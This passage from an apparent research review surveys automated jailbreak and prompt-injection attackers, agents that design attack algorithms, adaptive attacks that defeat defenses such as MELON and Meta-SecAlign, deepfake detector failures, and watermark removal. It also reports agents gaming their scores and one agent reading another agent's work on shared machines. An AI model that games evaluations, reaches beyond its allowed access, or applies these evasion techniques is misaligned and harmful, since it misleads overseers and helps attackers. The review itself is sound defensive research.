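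As a defense, Hagendorff and colleagues added a reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had asked for harmful material. With R1 as the attacker, the average harm rating fell from 1.84 to 0.86. They didn't measure whether the targets also refused harmless requests more often, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the reminder.

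### Small models trained to attack

A model's general ability is a much poorer guide to how well it attacks once someone trains it specifically to do so. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula might miss the improvement from such training, because training a small model to write jailbreaks may barely change its exam score.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers at Microsoft by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a group of messages for the same goal, and a judge gives each one a reward based on the target's reply. The training method, GRPO, then compares each reward r with the rest of its group:

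advantage = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes messages with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose one message out of eight earns a reward of 0.9 and the rest earn nothing. The successful message gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail equally, the attacker learns nothing from that group. To give weak attackers something to learn from, Bullwinkel and colleagues also rewarded messages for being coherent, staying on the goal and following the assigned strategy.

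The table shows success rates against GPT-4.1 on requests held out from training. GPT-4.1 was both the target and the judge during training, but a different model scored these final tests.

| Attacker | Messages per goal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 15.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 23.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model | 1 | 0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 5 | 27.5% | 90.0% |
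| Qwen2.5-14B | Up to 5 | 59.1% | 90.0% |

Before training, the larger Qwen2.5 model was the better attacker, as Panfilov and colleagues' results would predict. Training improved the attacks far more than doubling the model's size did, and with five messages the two trained models did equally well. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested attackers trained by an earlier method, SEMA. On the same requests, a 3-billion-parameter SEMA attacker succeeded 92.3% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter one 92.5%. On HarmBench, the larger one did slightly better, succeeding 84.5% of the time compared with 80.5%.

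The models in the table started with their refusal training intact, so part of the gain could have come from learning not to refuse. Another comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues suggests that this part was small. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed but no attack training succeeded 22.5% of the time with one message, about the same as the original. The clearest case is GPT-4o, a far more capable model than Qwen2.5-7B. With its refusals removed, it succeeded 11.6% of the time with up to five messages, and 45.8% when it used Crescendo.

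SEMA attackers write all their messages in advance, without seeing the target's replies. Their high scores suggest that a trained attacker doesn't need much of the feedback the usual loop provides, at least for goals like those it trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter attacker, which reads the replies, scored 91.0% on HarmBench, compared with 84.5% for its SEMA equivalent. Neither attacker had trained on HarmBench, so reading the replies may help most with unfamiliar goals.

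The same attacker also succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time against three models from Microsoft, Meta and Google that it hadn't been trained against. All three were small, with fewer than ten billion parameters, so this doesn't show that the attacker would succeed against a stronger one. As training went on, the attackers' prompts narrowed to a small set of framings, and existing techniques for preserving variety didn't solve the problem. A developer who saw a few of these attacks might be able to block many of the rest, although Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test that.

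In work at NVIDIA, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacking model could learn to pursue kinds of goal it hadn't been trained on (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*). They trained Qwen3-8B to write attacks that cause several kinds of unwanted behavior. A larger model wrote examples of each goal, suggested ways to disguise it and set the scoring rules. Training made Qwen3-8B's attacks more effective, both for these goals and for others it had never seen. For the new goals, the researchers measured success with detection software that had played no part in training, so the improvement can't have come merely from learning to score well with the training judge.

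### A small attacker that beat larger ones

Sometimes a small model does better without any special training. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) asked eight models to write questions that would lead a target to contradict a passage it had just read. For example, if the passage said a bridge opened in 1932, the attacker might ask why the opening was delayed until 1934. Each attacker wrote 1,500 questions for two targets, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

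Phi-3.5-mini, with about four billion parameters, had the highest success rates, at 10.27% against the smaller target and 13.00% against the larger. Llama-3.1-70B had rates of only 4.20% and 2.93%. Alotaibi and colleagues suggest that a model's design may matter more than its size. But their results also give some evidence that size helps. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model was more successful than the smaller one against both targets. The reverse was true only in the Phi family.

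These results are weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the questions tested accuracy rather than refusals, and the attackers never saw the replies and so couldn't revise their questions. The scoring was also unreliable. A jury of three models decided by majority vote whether each answer was faithful to the passage. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments, the jury's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, was only 0.325. Its accuracy was above 93%, but only about 5% of answers counted as unfaithful, so a jury that approved every answer would have done about as well. Phi-3.5-mini may have been good at misleading the targets, or its questions may just have confused the jury more often.

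### Newer targets

All these studies targeted models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have had more safety training. But attackers that rewrite their prompts can still jailbreak models released in 2026. In AI4I's tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, such attackers produced almost all the confirmed jailbreaks. The tests don't show whether the capability-gap curve would predict how often these attacks succeed.

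Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers trained against one model often did poorly against newer ones. The attacker in Anthropic's coding test is a partial exception. It did about as well on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, though that test involved prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

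## AI agents that design attack algorithms

In the jailbreak studies so far, people designed the attack procedure, such as PAIR or Crescendo, and a language model wrote the messages. An AI agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results without a person directing each step, so it can rewrite the procedure itself. It might add a stage, change how the program chooses between candidates, or borrow a step from another attack. Anyone can then run the finished program against new targets.

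A more capable model can therefore strengthen attacks by doing research to find a better way to search for them, even if it doesn't write more persuasive messages.

### The Claudini loop

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, tested this on white-box attacks against language models. (Panfilov also led the capability-gap study.) These attacks add a short string of tokens, x, to a prompt and search for the string that makes the target most likely to give a reply the attacker has chosen. If the tokens of that reply are t₁ to t_T, the search minimizes

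loss(x) = −Σ log p(t_i | prompt, x, t₁ … t_{i−1})

The loss is zero when the target is certain to give exactly the reply the attacker wants. An attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could a pixel, so researchers have published dozens of ways to search for tokens that lower the loss. The best known, GCG (2023), uses the target's gradients to pick promising replacements for single tokens, then tries them.

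The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, started with working code and scores for more than 30 earlier methods. In each round it read the existing code and results, designed and coded a variant, ran it on a fixed compute budget and used the outcome to plan the next one. The researchers then scored the finished methods on targets the agent had not seen.

One run attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that developers use to filter harmful messages. The attacks were meant to make the model label requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as safe. The revised version of *Claudini* reports that the best agent-designed method succeeded up to 80% of the time, while existing methods stayed below 50%. The original version, from March 2026, reported 40% for the agent-designed method and at most 10% for existing ones.

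Another run tested whether the agent could find methods that work more generally. The agent developed them on three small models, using random sequences of tokens as the chosen replies. Random replies have no meaning to exploit, so the main way to lower the loss is to search better. The researchers then tested the methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which had played no part in development and is trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. The goal was to make it print a particular word instead of doing the user's task. The best agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. In the March version, the best earlier method had scored 56%, so the stronger baseline cut the agent's lead by more than half.

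The 100% figure also comes from feeding tokens directly to the model. Some of the strings might break into different tokens when typed as text, so an attacker who could send only text might succeed less often.

### Tuning and other agents

Panfilov and colleagues tested whether the earlier methods could match the agent if they had better settings. They tuned these methods with Optuna, standard software that searches for good hyperparameters (settings such as the step size). They gave Optuna 100 trials for each of 25 earlier methods, and the agent 100 experiments in total. The agent beat Optuna's best result by its sixth experiment.

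They also repeated the run with other agents. The table gives the lowest loss each agent reached on the model Qwen-2.5-7B, first on the replies used in development and then on new replies.

| Source of the method | Loss in development | Loss on new replies |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same method, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
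| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The choice of agent mattered, since GLM-5.1 did worse than ordinary tuning and two others did far better. But the agents ran in different coding tools, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the model. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut. Because the added string was longer than the chosen reply, the search could start with the reply already inside the string. This method had the lowest loss, 0.04 on new replies, but it did worse than the tuned earlier methods against Meta-SecAlign, and the researchers excluded it.

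The agent-designed methods also had their largest lead on Qwen-2.5-7B. The best agent-designed method had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best earlier method after tuning. An earlier method still had the lowest loss on two of the five models, including Llama 2 7B, even though the agent had run 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

### Recombining published methods

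Most of the improvement came from combining published ideas. The Opus and Kimi runs independently arrived at the same combination of two earlier methods, differing mainly in three settings. Most versions the agents wrote changed only settings. When that stopped helping, the Opus agent added ways to escape dead ends, such as replacing some tokens at random when progress stalled. Panfilov and colleagues consider these additions the main source of new ideas, though such random restarts have long been used in other search problems.

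The agent needed the collection of earlier methods to do well. When it had only GCG to start from, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, worse than Optuna achieved by tuning an existing method. Opus had probably read about many of the missing methods during training. If so, having working code with measured results helped much more than knowing the ideas.

Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm, but they argue that their results are a lower bound on what such agents can do. Their setup let the agent learn only from complete experiments, while a human researcher would also test half-formed ideas and examine why an attack failed. Their argument is reasonable, but the GCG-only run suggests that, for now, such an agent gets much of its strength from published work.

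The agents also needed supervision. After about 95 versions in the first run against the safeguard model, Claude began making changes that improved its score without improving the algorithm. It tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best, then started each search from the best string found so far. The loss in development fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the gain didn't carry over to new requests. In another run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 found a Claude agent using the same machines, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and resumed it from an earlier point.

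### Attack programs that need only queries

Claudini's methods need the target's gradients, so they can't be used directly against a model whose developer keeps its weights private. Other agents write attack programs that only send messages to the target and read its replies.

*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), from Microsoft, used Claude Opus 4.6 to edit a program that generates jailbreaks. A fixed test then scored each version for success, variety and coverage of different harms and targets. Three 30-round runs against GPT-4.1 started from the same program and differed only in what the agent could edit. In the later rounds, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add written templates, and 79% when it could change anything in the program. This is good evidence that the freedom to write code helps, although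 the best single rounds with templates and with full freedom were close, at 83% and 85%. The agent with full freedom mostly kept its success rate high while producing varied attacks.

On models not used in development, AutoRISE's prompts had a success rate 17 percentage points higher than the strongest existing prompt collection. The existing collections were already public, and developers may have trained their models against them, so some of the gain may come from AutoRISE's prompts being new.

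*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converted 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and had an agent revise and combine them. Revision improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3% on the four models used in development. One method's success rate rose from 0.5% to 60.5% without a change to its central trick. Developers who block an old attack may therefore have blocked only one version of it.

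The improvement carried over unevenly to other models. Ma and colleagues tested the 11 best evolved methods and the five best originals on new goals. Across three models that the agent had never attacked, the evolved methods succeeded 64.6% of the time on average and the originals 37.5%. But on one of the three, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the evolved methods averaged 45% and the originals 46%. One evolved method that had succeeded 96.5% of the time in development succeeded 12% of the time on that model.

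A large collection of attack methods helps an attacker, who can switch methods when one fails. When Ma and colleagues let coding agents choose freely among the methods, with ten queries per goal, the agents achieved 80% of 50 goals against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 100% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Breaking defenses from their code

An agent that does the work of a security researcher should be able to find the weakness in a defense it has never seen. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 75 published defenses against adversarial images. For 51 of them, it uses the original research code or other researchers' versions of it. The other 24 come from a self-study course whose creators rewrote real defenses to be as easy to analyze as possible.

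The agent gets the defense's code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within a set limit on pixel changes. It breaks the defense if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The agent first gets the defended classifier to run, then makes gradients computable through the whole defense, tries a single gradient step, and finally extends that step to a full attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD).

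| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models performed about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defenses as the other model. A test made up of tidy exercises can therefore miss most of the progress that matters to an attacker.

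Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming, and a defense that resists attack only because its code is awkward isn't very secure. In the first version of the benchmark, the best agent on the research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed on 40 of the 51 defenses, and in 20 of those cases it never got the defended classifier running in a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Carlini and colleagues also found that the agent did no better when given the paper describing a defense or a paper describing a successful attack on it. These scores date from 2025, and agents have become much better programmers since, so current agents would probably break more.

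### Why defenses need adaptive attacks

Developers often test a defense against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defense and design an attack specifically for it. Such an attack is called adaptive.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero, and attacked each adaptively. Their automated attacks all propose candidates, score the results and use the scores to improve the next candidates. One trains a language model by reinforcement learning, another has a language model suggest changes to the most promising attacks, and a third uses gradients. Most of the defenses fell more than 90% of the time. Meta-SecAlign, for example, had a 2% attack success rate on a standard set of prompt injections and 96% against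 the adaptive search. (Claudini's 100% came from a different test, so it was not the first method to defeat this defense.)

Knowing how the defense MELON works raised an attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%. MELON runs an assistant twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it read, so MELON flags it. When the attacker knew this, the search found injections that took effect only in the first run.

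Training on known attacks failed for a similar reason. A model can learn to resist the examples it sees but not new variants. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, where adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when developers generated new attacks against the model throughout training.

These experiments don't show that the defenses are useless. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing resources to test whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They still recommend filters to stop unsophisticated attackers.

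A system that survives an automated attack may still be insecure. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in a competition succeeded in every case. The human result combines the successes of more than 500 people, so it doesn't mean that a typical person outperforms the search.

### Before or after deployment

Nasr and colleagues relied on existing attack ideas, so the developers of the 12 defenses could in principle have found many of the same weaknesses before publishing. That work takes skill and time, but agents reduce the need for both. AutoRISE's full run cost $116, took about 15 hours and needed no specialized hardware. In the first AutoAdvExBench tests, an attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74. Claudini's agents ran on subscriptions of $20 to $200, plus five data-center GPUs per run. Panfilov and colleagues argue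 that a defense shouldn't be called robust if it can't survive this kind of automated research. At these prices, developers have little reason not to test their defenses this way.

Developers of private models have an advantage in gradient-based attack research because they can use their own model's gradients before release, while outsiders can't unless the parameters leak. They don't have the same advantage in black-box research, because an attacker can develop methods on other models. RedDarwin's results suggest that the attacker may then need only a few queries to the deployed model, which would leave its developer little time to notice the attack.

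Testing before release also covers only the agents available at the time. Opus 4 broke about nine more of the 51 research defenses than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so a developer who had tested the same defenses with only the older model would have missed the extra failures. The developer of a hosted model can test again whenever a better agent appears and change any safeguards that fail, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change the safeguards in copies people have already downloaded.

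## Synthetic media that detectors miss

Someone who posts a fabricated video of a minister resigning can often use the generator's output without adding an adversarial perturbation. Whether a detector catches the video then depends on how it compares with the fakes in the detector's training data. Detection therefore tests the generator more directly than the earlier attacks do, because the result doesn't also depend on a search procedure or query budget.

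### Traces of particular generators

Most detectors are classifiers that developers train on a collection of real and fake media. Training rewards any feature that separates real from fake in that collection, even one that other fakes lack. Suppose every fake in the collection came from a program that pastes one person's face onto another's and leaves a faint seam along the jaw. The detector will learn to look for that seam. A video from a program that generates the whole scene has no seam, so the detector gives it a low suspicion score.

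*The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) gives some support to this example. Its detector was trained on 25,000 real images and 25,000 imitation fakes made by blending real images, with no actual deepfakes. It still reached a mean AUROC of 91.3%, better than leading detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated face videos. If signs of blending are enough to do that well on existing tests, many detectors may rely on them.

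Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors on separate collections of fake faces. Each detector was 94% to 99% accurate on fakes like those it had trained on, but accuracy fell to nearly 50% on fakes made by another method. Two of the methods were conventional computer-graphics programs, so the unfamiliar fakes were not always more advanced. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *How Generalizable are Deepfake Image Detectors?*, also found that detectors learn properties specific to certain synthesis methods.

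Most of the detectors' errors are missed fakes, not false alarms. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, trained 11 detectors on images from two older generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. One detector caught 98.1% of ProGAN's fakes but only 2.0% of those from R3GAN, a newer GAN. It correctly labeled 95.1% of the real images in the R3GAN test. Another detector, SAFE, caught 91.2% of the R3GAN images but only 0.8% of the face swaps made with BlendFace.

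Detectors can miss fakes from a familiar kind of generator when it is used in a new way. The detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) was 97% accurate on one category of Stable Video clips, but 37% accurate on clips that Stable Video Diffusion had made from a starting image, a method missing from its training data. Yet it was 86% accurate on videos from another source it had never seen, so a developer can't easily predict which new fakes a detector will miss.

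### Seven recent generators and nine detectors

Shykula and colleagues built their DF26 benchmark from clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. It contains 271 real clips and 2,420 generated ones, most of them about five seconds long. Gemini 2.5 wrote a description of each real clip from four of its frames, and every generator used for that clip got the same description. This keeps a detector from succeeding merely because the fakes show different scenes.

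Four of the seven generators are commercial and worked from the description alone: Google's Veo 3.1, SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine 1.0, Kling 3.0 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6. The other three, Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX 2.3, are open models that also made image-to-video clips, which start from the first frame of the real video.

All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++. Their AUROCs ranged from 75.6% to 94.3% on CelebDF++, a recent collection of face swaps and animated faces, and from 44.0% to 69.7% on DF26. DFD-FCG scored highest on CelebDF++ but fell to 49.8% on DF26, where GenD-PE scored highest.

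These pooled scores hide large differences between generators. The detector PwTF-DVD scored 92.9% on Wan 2.2's text-to-video clips but 26.7% on Veo 3.1's. Another detector, Effort, scored 13.6% on Grok's clips, much worse than guessing. Reversing its verdicts would give 86.4%, so Effort does detect a difference between Grok's clips and real ones but counts it as evidence that the Grok clips are real. A defender could use this only if they already knew that a clip came from Grok, because the same reversal would cut Effort's score on HunyuanVideo's text-to-video clips from 68.8% to 31.2%.

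Shykula and colleagues also ran 232 sessions in which volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged muted clips. The volunteers caught 52.6% of DF26's fakes, compared with 74.5% in CelebDF++ and 69.8% in another recent collection, DeepSpeak v2. They did better than chance on DF26, although Shykula and colleagues call 52.6% near chance. The volunteers labeled only 24.0% of DF26's real clips as fake, and guessing at that rate would have caught about 24% of the fakes. Averaged over real and fake clips, they were right 64% of the time. GenD-PE does equally well when its threshold is set so that it misclassifies real and fake clips at the same rate.

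### Clips that fool people but not detectors

The table compares the volunteers with the detectors on each set of clips. The last column averages the AUROCs of all nine detectors.

| Generator | Fakes people caught | GenD-PE AUROC | Average detector AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0, from text | 76.5% | 66.5% | 37.5% |
| Wan 2.6, from text | 75.2% | 88.3% | 65.1% |
| Kling 3.0, from text | 58.5% | 71.0% | 55.5% |
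| Wan 2.2, from text | 52.1% | 58.6% | 51.4% |
| Veo 3.1, from text | 47.5% | 76.6% | 40.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from an image | 46.0% | 64.8% | 50.9% |
| LTX 2.3, from text | 45.4% | 71.4% | 52.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from text | 42.7% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| Wan 2.2, from an image | 33.6% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| LTX 2.3, from an image | 25.2% | 81.5% | 72.0% |

People caught only 25.2% of LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips, about the rate at which they mistook real footage for fake, so this test gives no evidence that they could tell those clips from real footage. Three of the detectors scored between 79.5% and 83.8% on the same clips. On average, detectors did best on the three sets that people caught least often and worst on Grok's, which people caught most often.

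People and detectors appear to rely on different evidence. A viewer may notice a hand that bends the wrong way, while a detector can pick up a faint pattern in the pixels that no one would see. Making a video more convincing to people doesn't necessarily remove that pattern.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven conventional detectors on RA-Bench, which contains 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and similar events and 16,056 fakes that nine generators made from the real clips' first frames. The detectors averaged 47.5% AUROC on the 633 fakes that all five human reviewers had labeled real. They did about as badly on the rest of the benchmark, where their individual averages ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%. Liang, Ma and colleagues rightly conclude that videos that mislead people are also difficult for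 detectors, but fooling all five reviewers seems to have made a clip little harder for these detectors.

The two benchmarks also give different results on which generators fool people. Reviewers in RA-Bench caught 68.6% of the clips from open generators and 52.9% of those from commercial ones. In DF26, the commercial clips were easier for people to catch. The benchmarks differ in subjects, generators and methods, so neither result gives a general ranking of generators by realism.

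Changes to a clip after generation can affect detection more than the choice of generator. Liang and colleagues also tested multimodal language models fine-tuned to detect fake video. Across five configurations, these models caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes before simulated sharing on social media and 1.4% afterward.

### Old training data or better generation

Detectors might fail on DF26 because their training data are old or because recent generators leave little to detect. To find out which, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on new fakes. They started from its general-purpose image network, without the FaceForensics++ training, and trained it only on official statements, using 71 real clips and their image-to-video counterparts from one open generator. They then tested it on the other two kinds of scene. The table gives its AUROC for each commercial generator and the average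 over all ten sets of clips.

| Training data | Grok 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 69.9% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 50.6% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 72.3% |

Training on HunyuanVideo raised the detector's score on Veo 3.1 from 76.6% to 95.6%, although the training data included no Veo clips. The training closed about four fifths of the gap to a perfect score on Veo and nine tenths on Grok. On a public leaderboard of viewers' preferences, HunyuanVideo was rated lowest of the seven generators and Grok highest. Grok's videos therefore still contain traces that a detector can learn to recognize from HunyuanVideo's.

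The other training data worked much less well. Clips from Wan 2.2 left the average score almost unchanged, and clips from LTX 2.3 lowered it. Training on LTX's image-to-video clips even reduced the score on new clips of the same kind, from 86.5% to 78.5%. The training set was small, so the detector may have learned features of podiums and press rooms that don't carry over to other scenes. A larger and more varied set might have avoided this, so the results don't show that LTX is a bad source of training data in general.

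None of the three choices helped with Kling 3.0. Its clips may contain few traces, or their traces may not resemble those of the three open generators. Training on Kling clips would help distinguish these explanations, but the platform that supplied the clips forbids this in its terms.

For Veo and Grok, then, old training data explain most of GenD-PE's failure. Retraining closed only about two fifths of the gap for Wan 2.6, which had been the easiest of the four commercial generators for GenD-PE to detect before retraining. There is weaker evidence that better generation also contributes. Across the seven text-to-video sets, the nine detectors tended to do worse on higher-rated generators, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between rating and difficulty. But this correlation is based on only seven data points, and the files differ in other ways. The open generators' clips have average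 bitrates of 0.7 to 1.2 megabits per second, compared with 3.3 for real clips and 2.6 to 4.9 for commercial ones. The commercial clips could be harder to detect partly because their compression is closer to that of real footage.

### A limit on every detector

Better training data can't help once generated media have the same distribution as real media. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, worked out how the best possible detector declines as the two distributions converge. They measure the gap between them by the total variation distance

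TV(M, H) = max over E of | P_M(E) − P_H(E) |

Here M is the distribution of machine-made items, H is the distribution of human-made ones, and E is any property an item could have. TV is the largest difference between how often machine-made and human-made items have the same property. If some property appears in 70% of machine-made texts and 20% of human ones, and no other property separates them better, TV is 0.5. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

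A detector flags items that have some property, so the share of fakes it catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Applying this limit at every threshold and taking the area under the resulting curve gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The ceiling is 87.5% (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125) when TV is 0.5, and 59.5% (0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005) when TV is 0.1. The limit is stricter for a detector that must rarely make false accusations. At a TV of 0.5, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 51% of the fakes.

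The bound applies to images and video as well as text. It also means that a detector can reach a high AUROC only if the distributions are far apart. The retrained detector's 95.6% on Veo 3.1 implies a TV of at least 0.70, ignoring sampling error. Some of that distance may come from encoding rather than generation, but the theoretical limit can't be why the original detectors did so badly on those clips.

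Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models improve. In an artificial language simple enough to calculate TV exactly, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with the web text the models had learned to imitate, and the estimated TV again fell as size increased. To make the estimate possible, they sorted the tokens into five groups and compared only sequences of groups. This discards most of what distinguishes one text from another, so the true TV could be much larger. The trend is plausible, but these experiments can't show how close current models are to the limit.

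### Many samples from one source

A small statistical distance between single human-made and AI-generated items can become a large one between collections of them. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of a social media account that may be a bot, where an investigator can examine hundreds of posts together instead of judging each one alone.

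Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of a person's. A detector that checks a single post for the phrase has an AUROC of only 55%. If it counts how many of 100 independent posts contain the phrase, its AUROC rises to about 92%, because a bot will average 55 and a person 45, and each count typically varies by about five either way. With 400 posts, the AUROC is above 99%.

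Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples n needed to reach an AUROC of A grows at least in proportion to

(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − A))

If a better generator halves the total variation distance between the distributions of real and synthetic media, the investigator needs about four times as many samples to tell them apart. Detection remains possible in principle until the distributions are identical.

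This reply is mathematically correct, but it assumes the samples are independent and come from the same source. A person who writes half the posts and has a model write the rest would weaken the signal. An investigator often has only one item to judge, such as a student's essay or a leaked recording. A longer item can help, as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out, but the investigator usually can't choose its length.

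### Faces and voices in identity checks

A bank that verifies customers by video is in a better position because it can ask for more footage. Its check needs to establish whose face it is and whether a live person is in front of the camera. A face recognizer only establishes whose face it is, and the faces that Han and colleagues generated from leaked embeddings often passed face recognition. A recognizer that isn't designed to detect fakes should accept a convincing fake of the right person, so the security of the check depends on the test for a live person.

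DF26 suggests that a detector trained only on old face swaps would be bad at spotting newer fakes in a bank's identity check. But the benchmark's clips are short recordings of speeches, while a bank can require a particular camera or ask the customer to turn their head at an unpredictable moment. The benchmark's miss rates therefore don't measure how often an attack on a bank would succeed.

The consequences of a failure also depend on where the detector is used. Cao and Gong added random noise to images from one deepfake collection and found that standard software could no longer locate the face in at least 80% of them. A detector on a social network might let such an image through because it has no face to examine, while an identity check could refuse it.

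Cloned voices raise the same two questions. A speaker recognizer may accept a clone because it sounds like the customer, so a separate detector has to identify the speech as synthetic. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) treats the variety of speech generators and the variety of recordings in a detector's training data as the two main influences on how well it detects unfamiliar fakes. DF26 excludes sound, so it doesn't measure how often a cloned voice would get through, alone or with a matching face.

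### Watermarks and regeneration

Developers can add a watermark, a hidden signal that a matching detector can find later, rather than rely on traces their generators leave by accident. Watermarking increases TV in the bound.

A common text watermark uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, then makes the model favor green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token human text will contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about seven. A watermarked text with 150 green tokens would be about seven standard deviations above that, too many to be a coincidence.

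Image watermarks vary more. Some add a faint pattern to the finished picture. Others change the generator's parameters so that everything it produces carries the mark. Still others hide the mark in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, and the detector recovers that noise by running the diffusion process backward.

In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) remove invisible watermarks by regenerating the image. The attacker adds enough random noise to obscure the watermark, then has a generator reconstruct a clean picture. The generator fills in plausible detail but isn't designed to restore the hidden signal. Zhao and colleagues prove that this works against watermarks that make small changes to pixels. A watermark that changes what the picture shows, such as the arrangement of objects, may survive because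 the reconstruction preserves it.

*Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025) proves that an ideal regeneration leaves no information about the hidden message. In practice, attackers face a tradeoff, because the noise that removes the message also destroys parts of the picture they want to keep. A better generator can convincingly repair a picture damaged by more noise, but the restored picture may show a different person, as in Schwethelm and colleagues' privacy tests. An attacker who needs a recognizable politician has to keep the noise well below that level.

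*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) argues that regeneration attacks get stronger as generators improve, with no extra effort by the attacker. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the attack method matters at least as much as the generator's quality. They tested attacks on nine watermarks, eight of which carry a hidden message, and measured how many of the message's bits a detector still recovered, where guessing gives 50%. Two simple regeneration attacks left the average for those eight at about 80% and barely affected some of the most robust.

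MarkNull lowered the share of watermark bits left intact to 53.1%. It adjusts the picture's compressed representation inside a diffusion model until it no longer correlates with the noise the picture seems to have come from, while keeping the visible image nearly the same. The attack used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is older than the models that made the watermarked images. Four other attacks that used Stable Diffusion 1.5 left between 57% and 65% of the bits intact, so the differences among the five attacks came from the method rather than the generator.

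The 53.1% average overstates how completely the watermarks were removed, because some marks fell below 50% and pulled it down. On a watermark called VINE, the detector still recovered 64.9% of the bits. That could be enough to identify the mark, since if a message has 100 bits, an unmarked picture will match 65 or more of them only about 0.2% of the time. But Cao and colleagues also report a 100% success rate against SynthID-Image, Google's watermark for AI-generated pictures. *SynthID-Image* (2025) had listed regeneration among the attacks the system must withstand.

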